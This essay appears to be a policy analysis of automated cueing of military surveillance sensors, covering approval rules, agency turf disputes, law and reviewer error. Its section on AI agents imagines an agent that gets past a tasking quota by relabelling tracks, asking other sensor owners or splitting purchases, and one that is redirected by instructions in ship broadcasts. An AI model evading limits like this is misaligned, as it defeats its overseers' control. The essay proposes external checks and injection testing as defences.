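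CSIS also expects AI models to learn from how analysts have tasked sensors and searched for targets, so that daily tasking needs less human involvement. This makes it harder to know what anyone has approved, because an officer can read a rule that allows four pictures a day but can't find an equivalent rule in a model trained on years of past tasking. The model may also have learned habits that its trainers would reject, such as neglecting a stretch of coast because analysts rarely had time for it.

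The CSIS brief presents decentralised selection as a possible result of better technology, but it does not set caps on sensor time, expiry dates or a procedure for refusing a cue. The MITRE proposal includes some of these, and the CSIS brief would need similar limits before an approver could know what they were agreeing to.

### When another organisation owns the sensor

Standing approval is simplest when one commander controls every sensor the rule might use. But three organisations have spent years disputing their roles in American satellite surveillance.

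The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys commercial satellite images for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys analysis of images and distributes the results. Under the Department of Defense's *Tri Seal Exec Summary*, a 2023 document on protecting commercial satellites, NGA also helps direct tasking by ranking requests and settling conflicts between them for the imagery companies under contract to the NRO. The Space Force joined this arrangement after its creation in 2019 and began buying reports through its Tactical Surveillance, Reconnaissance and Tracking (TacSRT) program.

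Buying a report can lead to new collection, because the company may have to acquire new images to write it. So the argument about purchasing was partly about who could get a commercial satellite to take new images. A congressional committee was also concerned, according to Defense Daily, that the way agencies prioritised tasking "may not best suit" combatant commanders, the officers who run US military operations in each region.

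Gen. Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, argued that TacSRT did a different job from the intelligence agencies. In Breaking Defense's *NGA, Space Force ink accord on responsibilities for buying commercial ISR* (2025), he said its products focused on speed and would often lack analytical rigour, and that using one for targeting would be "a bridge too far". GAO describes a case in December 2024 in which a TacSRT report helped identify possible secret airstrips in Ecuador. The Ecuadorian government then investigated and disabled them.

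The organisations reached two agreements in 2025. One lets the Space Force and the NRO pass money to each other so that each can use the other's contracts. The other, between the Space Force and NGA, concerns TacSRT. NGA says this agreement sets out who acquires and provides commercial imagery and related products, and aims to reduce duplication. Neither side had released the text when Breaking Defense reported the signing.

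Collins wrote in September 2026 that the three had "finally settled" the dispute, but GAO's audit from the previous week gives reason for caution. In 2022, GAO advised the Department of Defense to establish clear roles for acquiring commercial satellite imagery and put them in its guidance, and as of March 2026 the department had not done so. The agencies probably have a working arrangement for purchases, but without published terms or updated guidance, an outsider cannot tell who would win a conflict over a particular satellite.

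The Senate Armed Services Committee has also asked how the Space Force avoids duplicating existing surveillance programmes and keeps TacSRT from straying into activities that normally fall under intelligence oversight, and these questions remain unanswered. A picture of a ship might count as a planning aid for a commander or as intelligence collection, which is subject to additional rules. Saltzman said in a May 2025 speech (*Remarks by Chief of Space Operations Gen. Chance Saltzman*) that the Space Force has both military and intelligence responsibilities, and called its relationship with organisations like the NRO and NGA "more of a work in progress".

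Albon (2026) reports in *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill calls on the Space Force to use more commercial data, which may raise the stakes of approving tasking.

A separate argument concerns who should task the satellites that will use radar to track moving objects on the ground. Breaking Defense's *GMTI emerges as new front in Space Force NGA turf battle* (2024) described a plan in which the NRO would run the satellites from day to day while Space Force personnel managed tasking for combatant commanders. Miller supported this division and, according to SpaceNews, insisted that commanders, not intelligence officials, should control the sensors. NGA had traditionally decided whose requests came first, and a former intelligence official told reporters that the agency felt "completely cut out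 of the loop".

NGA was developing a Joint Mission Management Center, which was still a concept in May 2024 (Albon, 2024, *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency creating space intel hub*). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Zeroes in on Targeting from Orbit, but Timeline Unclear*, Burt, a Space Force general, said her service was working with the NRO and NGA in the centre and drawing on NGA's expertise with moving targets. This cooperation is useful, but it does not establish who has the final say over a sensor.

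Under these arrangements, the same cue could go to different approvers depending on the follow-up. If the best follow-up to the radar detection is an image from a company under contract to the NRO, NGA ranks the request. If TacSRT buys a report instead, the purchase goes through the Space Force and may fit a category that the GSA has already approved. If the best option is for one of the new radar satellites to keep following the ship, Space Force personnel would manage the tasking under the 2024 plan.

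A standing rule that covered all three would need consent from each organisation. To preserve every owner's authority, Flanagan and colleagues would have the owners agree unanimously on a joint plan and commit their sensors in advance. They admit that such agreements tend to be slow to reach and make it hard to ask later for more than was first agreed. Standing approval can therefore move the delay from the day of the detection to the months before it. That usually suits a cable that needs watching all year, but it doesn't help in a crisis nobody planned for.

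### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on human control of military AI, concerns autonomy in weapon systems and does not cover most sensor cues. Its January 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore does not apply to an unarmed satellite that turns its camera towards a ship, however little a human was involved in the decision.

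The boundary is less clear on an armed aircraft. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that cue potential targets to an operator, so the directive can cover cueing when it is part of a weapon. A detection that leads to an unregulated camera movement on one aircraft could therefore lead to a regulated weapon function on another.

Directive 3000.09 may also be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September 2026. A new edition could alter the exclusion for unarmed platforms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't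 Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. Its companion framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards, including human oversight, for others it considered high-impact. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 also rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That wording appears to include the framework, so its requirements may now apply only where an agency has kept them in its own rules.

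The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the replacement memorandum calls for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Crowell & Moring add that the memorandum bars the use of AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency directors accountable for following privacy and civil-liberties rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on rights as "lip service". Either way, a term like "controllable" doesn't settle what form approval should take, since an agency could apply it to per-cue approval, a veto window or a standing rule with an off switch.

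Laws on particular kinds of collection are more specific. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Here "tasking" means directing collection at an identifier such as an email address. A special court reviews the government's targeting procedures but does not approve each target. Under the National Security Agency's procedures, an analyst must assess whether the user is reasonably believed to be a foreigner outside the United States and record the basis for that belief.

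Section 702 combines standing approval with a decision about each target. Software could suggest an email address linked to the ship near the cable, but the ship's suspicious position would not establish who uses the address or where that person is. The agency must also keep checking after collection starts, because a target who travels to the United States is no longer eligible. Other rules, not Section 702, would govern an aircraft picking up the ship's radio over the open sea. Congress extended Section 702 for two years in April 2024, so its status after April 2026 depends on later legislation.

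Imagery of the United States has separate limits. Air Force rules on intelligence oversight, for example, have required units that want such imagery to prepare a proper use memorandum, in which an official certifies what the unit wants to collect, where, and how it will use the images. The memorandum usually covers up to a year. It gives standing approval that the collection is lawful, but it would not allow software to add a new purpose because a detector had found something interesting nearby. A cross-cueing system that might follow a ship from the open ocean into an American harbour therefore needs data on where the harbour begins.

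A law can allow fast approval and still require independent review. Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant to intercept a particular person's communications normally needs approval from both a government minister and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first, but a commissioner must then decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. If the commissioner refuses, the interception must stop as soon as practicable, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

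Under the British rule, the minister still decides before collection begins, so software may not start an interception alone. The rule also gives the later review consequences, which a monthly report on past cues might not have. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, covers its use across defence, not only in weapons.

### AI agents that write their own requests

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and uses other programs to carry it out. An agent could handle an entire cue by reading the radar detection, looking up satellite passes, writing the request and answering follow-up questions.

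Simple cueing software fills in the same fields every time, but an agent can choose what to ask for and how to justify it, which gives it more ways to exceed its authority. Suppose an agent has to find out what the ship near the cable is doing, under the rule that allows four pictures a day, and has used all four without identifying the ship. It might try to finish the job in ways nobody authorised, such as asking a different sensor owner for a fifth picture, listing the ship under a new track number to restart the count, or requesting an intercept of the crew's phones.

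An instruction to respect the limits is weak protection, because the agent would then be interpreting its own limits. It is safer to have a separate program check every request against the rule, with no way for the agent to change either one. That program would need several powers:

- It lets the agent submit cues but never gives it the credentials to command a sensor.
- It counts pictures by location and time as well as by track number, and adds up requests to different owners.
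- It sends a request to a person if the sensor, area or purpose falls outside the rule.
- It keeps a record of refusals, so that the agent cannot take a rejected cue to another owner unnoticed.
- It stops accepting requests when the rule expires, and only a person can renew it.

Cumulative counting also matters for spending. Under the GSA's purchase categories, an agent could try to buy a report that exceeds a cost limit by splitting it into two orders below the limit. Human buyers can do this too, but an agent could do it hundreds of times before anyone read the invoices.

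MITRE's division between orchestrator and scheduler suits this arrangement. The agent could act as the orchestrator and propose collections, while the scheduler enforces the limits that each sensor's owner has approved. If one agent did both jobs, it would be checking its own requests.

A program that checks an agent's cues can confirm that a ship is 3 kilometres from a cable, but not that the agent is right to call the ship a "suspected saboteur". If a person has to approve the cue, the request should therefore include the original image and score, taken directly from the detector, because the approver may otherwise be judging the agent's writing rather than the evidence.

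An agent might also mistake text in the data it reads for an instruction, since crews can type free text into some of the messages their ships broadcast. The agent would need testing against such messages before it was allowed to request collection, because a crew that tricked it could send a camera to a place of the crew's choosing.

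## Whether human reviewers catch bad cues

The usual argument for having a person approve each cue is that the reviewer will stop most of the false ones. This assumes that the reviewer has time to examine each cue, has evidence the machine did not use, can recognise the error, and is free to refuse.

Even a reviewer who stops most false cues can approve more false cues than correct ones. In the 10,000-ship example, the detector raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If a reviewer approved every correct alert and rejected 80 of the false ones, about 20 of the 29 approved cues would still be false.

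### Nine hours of checking

Suppose the 10,000 ships pass through the region in one day, so the detector raises about 109 alerts that day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 545 minutes, or just over nine hours, so one analyst could not finish in an eight-hour shift. Five minutes is an assumption, but it is not long if the reviewer has to open the image, look for a matching identity broadcast and find out what the camera would otherwise photograph.

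The alerts may also arrive together, after a single satellite pass. A lone reviewer would then take six hours to reach the 72nd alert. By that time, given the forecast errors used earlier, the ship would have only about an 11 percent chance of being in the camera's frame. About a third of the alerts would wait even longer, so many of those cues would be useless however well the reviewer judged them.

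A higher threshold would shorten the queue. The stricter setting in the earlier example produced 16 alerts, which take 80 minutes to check, but it missed three more ships of interest. Reviewers could also spend less time on each alert. Checking all 109 alerts would take 36 minutes at 20 seconds each. According to reports quoted in the discussion of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Israeli operators approved some targets from an AI system called Lavender that quickly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong.

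Automation can also leave fewer people to do the checking. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, needed twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than two thousand. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment in battle management, AI produced more recommendations, faster, with comparable accuracy. If accuracy stays the same while the number of recommendations rises, reviewers have more wrong ones to catch.

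### Evidence the machine did not use

A reviewer who sees only the radar image and the score mostly repeats the detector's work. This can still help, because people and neural networks make different mistakes. But a reviewer is more useful with information the detector didn't have, such as a chart showing a drilling platform at that position or a coastguard report that a freighter has broken down.

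Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations*, argues that people are essential in open-ended surveillance, where nobody can list the targets in advance, because they can use information that is hard to quantify and can negotiate with the operators of other sensors, who may see a different part of the situation. Schaffner's doubts about what computers could do concern the software of 2016, and some are now outdated. The point about access to information still holds, because a detector that receives only radar pixels cannot take a coastguard report into account.

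Reviewers may also become worse at recognising errors over time. Arthur, Ayers and colleagues argue in *Human-On-The-Loop* that imagery analysts learn to spot subtle signs by constantly looking at images, and that looking at fewer will make them less sensitive to those signs. Three of the four authors worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The paper supports this argument with an analogy to London taxi drivers and does not measure analysts' performance, but the argument gives a reason to worry about staff who see only the images a machine has flagged.

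Reviewers can also forget what an alert means. *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (Hart, 2020) describes a sensor that flags anything unusual. If commanders repeatedly order strikes after its reports, staff may start to treat it as a threat detector, although the sensor has not changed. Hart, a US Air Force major, presents this as a scenario, without data on how often it happens. In the cable example, the same habit would lead reviewers to read "large ship with no identity broadcast" as "probable saboteur" after a few tense weeks.

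### Experiments on machine advice

In the largest experiment on this question, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) gave each person five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

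People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people more willing to defer. But these figures include people who correctly changed a wrong answer, so they don't measure automation bias alone.

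The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's, so the participants' deference is weak evidence of how a trained analyst would behave.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public,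 after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and age.

The paper also reports that both groups often rejected correct AI advice, cadets in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Both figures are open to doubt. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper reports 516. It therefore seems to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept their answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice, and the true rejection rate is unclear.

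The cadets fell for wrong advice about half as often as the public and got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the matched public sample. These results weaken Horowitz and Kahn's case for surveying the public, which was that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Training may explain the gap, but the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widespread, and the cadets came from a single institution. The cadets were also not working analysts, and a 12-minute survey cannot show how anyone performs in the eighth hour of a shift.

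Experiments with intelligence staff are scarcer. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without an AI tool. They were studying how much the tool could add to military analysis, not whether its users would catch its mistakes.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a much larger military sample. Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier on Security. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference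 disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

Comparing approval rates by source shows which sources people trust, but not how many wrong recommendations they catch. The stakes are also much lower in sensor tasking, so an officer who distrusts a machine's recommendation to bomb a building may readily approve its recommendation to photograph one.

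The quality of the machine's advice also affects trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People may also keep using an aid that is so unreliable they would do better to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws partly on a 2007 paper by Wickens and Dixon, puts that threshold at a reliability of about 75 percent.

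That threshold is hard to apply to cues, because the ship detector classifies about 99 percent of all ships correctly but only about 8 percent of its alerts are correct. An agency that judged the detector by its overall reliability would expect reviewers to benefit from trusting it, even though nearly all the alerts they reviewed would be wrong.

### Rejecting good cues

Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when a system raises an alert, from reliance, assuming all is well when it doesn't. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues similarly distinguish the effects of wrong advice from those of missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Approving each cue checks only compliance, because a reviewer can reject a false alert but never sees a ship that the detector failed to flag.

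Alarm fatigue occurs when people become less likely to act on alarms after too many false ones. It could develop here, since a reviewer who rejected all 109 alerts without looking would be correct about 92 percent of the time.

Attentive reviewers can also miss real targets because targets are rare. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more when targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer. About 8 percent of the ship detector's alerts are real, so its reviewer would be working in that range.

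*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare: they give up searching sooner, and they demand more evidence before calling something a target. Giving up early should matter less for cues than for a search of a whole image, because an alert already shows the reviewer where to look. The demand for more evidence still applies, and it reduces both false alarms and correct detections. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that pattern in studies of X-ray baggage.

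Rarity should therefore make reviewers better at stopping false cues and worse at approving real ones. Suppose the reviewer rejects 80 of the 100 false alerts but also 30 percent of the 9 correct ones, missing about three ships of interest. About 26 cues go ahead, of which 20 are false and 6 are real.

Students are better stand-ins for professionals here than in the studies of trust in AI. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists and airport screeners show similar effects to novices. But people don't miss more targets in every task when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such rise in missed lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. A large ship on open water might be similarly easy to spot, but a partly hidden vehicle would not be.

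Feedback could make the problem worse. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the effect shrank or disappeared. A cue reviewer would get feedback only on the cues they approve, and the second picture would usually show a harmless ship. Nobody takes a second picture after a rejection, so the reviewer would never learn that they had rejected a real target. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, but it would plausibly teach reviewers to reject more and more cues.

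A more precise detector would make real targets less rare among the alerts. With the tenfold lower false-alarm rate from the earlier example, 47 percent of alerts would be correct, so reviewers would see real targets about as often as in a typical laboratory baseline. But people are also more likely to stop checking a detector that seems dependable, so an agency that improves its detector should expect its reviewers' errors to shift from rejecting good cues towards accepting bad ones.

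### The Patriot losses of 2003

Freedom to refuse is hard to test in a laboratory, because participants have no commander and are not risking their careers. The use of Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how an organisation can weaken that freedom. Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose software tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. Its batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because established practice favoured the automatic settings.

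According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

All four conditions for effective review were poorly met. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, which might have contradicted the software. They had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. They were free to hold fire, but their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

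Sensor tasking differs from the crew's situation in two important ways. The crew thought a missile was about to hit them, so refusing looked like the more dangerous choice, whereas an officer who refuses a cue risks losing a photograph. The officer also usually has more than a minute to decide. Refusing should therefore be easier in sensor tasking, although the low stakes also give the officer less reason to look closely. The comparison is more useful when applied to preparation, because a cue reviewer, like the crew, can be short of outside information and trained mainly to keep up.

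A single disaster cannot show how often people defer to machines, and people can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Ways to improve review

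One proposal is to show reviewers the raw image before the machine's verdict, so that they form their own judgement first. The aircraft experiments used this order but had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show whether the order helped. Kahn and colleagues report from other research that the best designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust. Independent checking also takes time. An extra minute per review would add almost two hours across the 109 alerts.

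Inserting known test cases has better experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar L shapes in 250 real images, 10 percent of which contained a T. Half of the students also saw 50 extra images scattered among the real ones. These all contained a T, and after each answer the students were shown where it was. The other half saw a block of 50 extra images, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets with the extra images than without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

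The benefit was narrow, however. When students searched for two letters, they improved most on the one that appeared more often in the test images. Eye tracking suggested that the tests had drawn the students' attention to that letter's features. Test cues based on known spy ships might therefore do little to help reviewers recognise a fishing boat converted for spying. Airports already use a similar method, in which software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, mostly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

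Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Becker and colleagues also list several measures that failed to remove the effect of rarity, including a forced delay before answering and eye-tracker feedback on areas the person had not yet looked at.

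A cue reviewer tested at the same rate as the students, with one test for every five real images, would get about 22 extra alerts a day and need nearly two more hours to review them. An agency would also need to include known false cues, because tests with real targets measure only how often reviewers reject good cues. It would have to keep the test cues out of the scheduler so that approving one did not move a satellite.

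Auditing rejected cues would correct the lopsided feedback, although the case for it is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. The reviewer who wrongly rejects 3 real ships rejects about 83 alerts in all. If the agency photographed four of these at random each day, it could expect to find about four ships of interest in a month's 120 pictures. Four ships would be enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure a small change. The person checking the pictures should not know which cues the reviewer rejected, or they may repeat the first judgement.

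Cues that the detector never sent are harder to audit. In the example, the detector misses one ship of interest among the 9,891 it does not flag, so staff checking pictures at random would almost never find it. They would do better to sample ships that scored just below the threshold, or to start with ships that another source later showed to be of interest and check whether the detector had flagged them.

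The last option is to send people only the uncertain cases and let software accept or reject the rest. If a third of the 109 alerts needed a person, the review would take about three hours. Removing the obvious false alarms would also make real targets more common among the remaining alerts, which should reduce the effect of rarity.

Sending reviewers only the ambiguous alerts works only if the scores are calibrated, because a confident mistake would never reach a reviewer. It also gives people the cases in which they are most likely to rely on the software. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. If Arthur and colleagues are right that analysts maintain their skills by looking at a lot of imagery, seeing only ambiguous cases could also leave reviewers less sure of what an ordinary ship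 looks like. Adding a random sample of high- and low-scoring alerts would give them that practice, and it would be the only routine check on the cases the software was sure about.

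## What false alarms cost when the response is more collection

Even when the worst result of a false cue is another look, software can send cues freely only if there was no better use for the sensor, nobody else notices the look, it intrudes on nobody, and the software learns correctly from the result.

### Displaced collection

Suppose the camera in the 10,000-ship example can take 20 follow-up pictures a day. The detector raises about 109 alerts, 9 of them correct, and the software ranks them all equally. If it picks 20 at random, the expected number of real targets among them is:

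20 × 9 / 109 ≈ 1.7

The camera would therefore photograph, on average, fewer than two of the nine ships of interest, and the other 18 or so pictures would be of harmless ships. On about 15 percent of days, it would photograph none of the nine.

Ranking the alerts by score helps a lot. The stricter threshold in the earlier example left 6 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so the 16 highest-scoring alerts include 6 ships of interest. A camera that worked down the list would photograph all 6 and could still take more pictures. But this works only if correct alerts tend to score higher than false ones, which may not be true in places missing from the detector's training data.

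A quota, like the daily cap in the standing rule for the cable, protects planned collection. A separate cap for each area would prevent one harbour full of recreational boats from using up the whole quota. But if alerts aren't ranked, false ones mostly take collection away from real targets still waiting in the queue instead of from planned collection.

Some sensors have unused capacity, but American commanders have said they get far less surveillance than they need. Adm. Harry Harris, then head of U.S. Pacific Command, told senators that only about a tenth of his requirements were met, according to Defense Daily's *PACOM Can Meet Only 10 Percent Of Its ISR Needs, Commander Says*. Gen. Philip Breedlove gave a similar figure for European Command, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both statements are several years old, and commanders who want more aircraft have a reason to set their requirements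 high. Officials in Washington still seem worried about the shortage. The U.S. Code requires briefings on commanders' intelligence requests and the gaps that unmet ones would leave, and Hansell (2026), the Pentagon's intelligence chief, told Congress in April that his department was investing in more airborne surveillance for commanders.

The best measurement of displacement comes from policing. ShotSpotter uses machine learning and microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect gunfire. A human reviewer screens out apparent false alarms before police go to the scene. Chicago introduced it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) uses this gradual rollout to estimate ShotSpotter's effect on emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer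 to these calls, officers arrived 13 percent later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9 percent.

Topper and Ferrazares (2024) explain the delays in a draft of the study. ShotSpotter produced about 70 dispatches a day, which took up about 75 hours of officers' time, and each alert had the same top priority as a call about a threat to someone's life. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which is consistent with alerts using up scarce staff. About 45 percent of the arrival times were missing, so the evidence for slower dispatch is stronger than the evidence for later arrival. The study also covers correct alerts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms.

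Chicago shut down ShotSpotter in September 2024. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, response times to the most urgent calls then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that previously had sensors, about twice the drop elsewhere. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis leaves out gunshot calls and cannot show that the shutdown caused the improvement. Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable if the aim is to measure what happened to other calls. But response times also fell in areas without sensors, so something else was also speeding up responses, and the rollout study is better evidence.

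### Decoys and false ship positions

An adversary can create false alarms on purpose. In February 2021, public tracking data showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. The analyst Bjorn Bergman identified a distinctive pattern in the false position broadcasts, searched a worldwide database for it, and found suspect tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels over about 11 months (*Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Global Fishing Watch).

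Bergman could match the tracks of 15 of these vessels to satellite images taken at the same time, and none of the images showed a ship at the reported position. One set of tracks put a British aircraft carrier and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, but the image showed none of them. He also checked the same 15 vessels at times when their broadcasts looked normal, and each time there was a ship at the reported position.

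These tracks show that false positions can pass for real ones, but not that anyone created them to divert a sensor. Bergman did not know who was responsible. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer, told a radio programme carried by KENW (2021) that he had suspected Russia until he saw that some Russian ships had false tracks too. Other false tracks seem meant to hide a ship's real position. In early 2023, according to Global Fishing Watch, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away. A camera cued to those positions would have photographed empty water, whatever the reason for the false tracks.

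An adversary can use false tracks to divert the camera from ships of interest. If false tracks added 100 alerts to the 109 in the example, and all ranked equally, the camera's 20 pictures would include an average of 0.9 ships of interest instead of 1.7. In 2020, CSIS predicted that adversaries would use AI to flood American collection with disinformation on a scale that could overwhelm analysts.

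Physical decoys such as dummy missile launchers can have the same effect. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, radar can find a suspicious object and an optical camera can then determine whether it is a decoy or a real launcher. Checking a decoy uses up an image even if the identification is always correct.

Some checks don't need another sensor. Land-based antennas usually receive ships' broadcasts from no more than about 60 miles away, but an antenna in Poland supposedly picked up one of the suspect positions from more than 300 miles away. Software could look for contradictions like this before it sends a cue. When Bergman needed pictures, he used ones that two European satellites had already taken on routine passes, so his checks didn't displace any other collection.

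### What a response gives away

A satellite passes over whether or not its camera is on, so a ship's crew would struggle to tell that a cue had led to a photograph. An aircraft that changes course is much easier to notice. If an aircraft arrived every time a ship stopped within 5 kilometres of the cable, and never when a ship stopped farther away, an observer could work out roughly how close a ship had to be to trigger a cue.

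Air forces already worry about what their responses reveal. Polish fighters intercepted Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft 12 times in 2026, up from three in each of the previous two years, according to a count cited in *Polish fighter jets intercept Russian spy plane over Baltic Sea* (Charpentreau, 2026). Poland's defence minister said Russia was "testing" Polish and allied air defences. The Il-20 can record radar emissions and communications, so Russia could learn from any signals the defenders send while responding, but the minister's accusation is not evidence of what it learned.

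Intercepting an unidentified military aircraft may be worth revealing that something triggered an alert. Responding to a false cue can reveal the same information without producing anything useful. An agency can reveal less by using satellites where possible and by sending some aircraft to randomly chosen places, so that an aircraft's arrival doesn't always mean something triggered an alert.

### Reconnaissance that looks like a threat

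People who see a reconnaissance aircraft approaching cannot tell why it was sent. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flown by Captain Charles Maultsby entered Soviet airspace, ran out of fuel and glided home to Alaska, according to the history blog Unredacted (2010). The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, complained in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* (1962) that the plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber" and might have pushed his country into "a fateful step".

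In his reply, reproduced in teaching materials from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Kennedy said the plane carried neither weapons nor cameras. It had been sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests and had strayed because of a navigational error. The case shows how dangerous a collection flight can look to the other side, even when unarmed and off course by accident, although no cue had sent this plane towards the Soviet Union.

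Reconnaissance aircraft can also be in danger without crossing a border. In September 2022, a Russian fighter pilot fired on an unarmed British aircraft over the Black Sea, according to intercepted communications described in *Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British spy plane last fall* (Lawless, 2023). The following March, an American surveillance drone crashed in the same region after an encounter with a Russian jet, according to *Russian jet, US drone crash over Black Sea, US military says* (Gould, 2023).

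The danger continued in April 2026, when one Russian fighter flew close enough to a British aircraft to disable its autopilot and another passed within six metres of its nose, according to the UK government's *RAF aircraft dangerously intercepted by Russian jets over Black Sea*. The British aircraft was a Rivet Joint, the same type that the US Air Force linked to other aircraft in its cross-cueing network.

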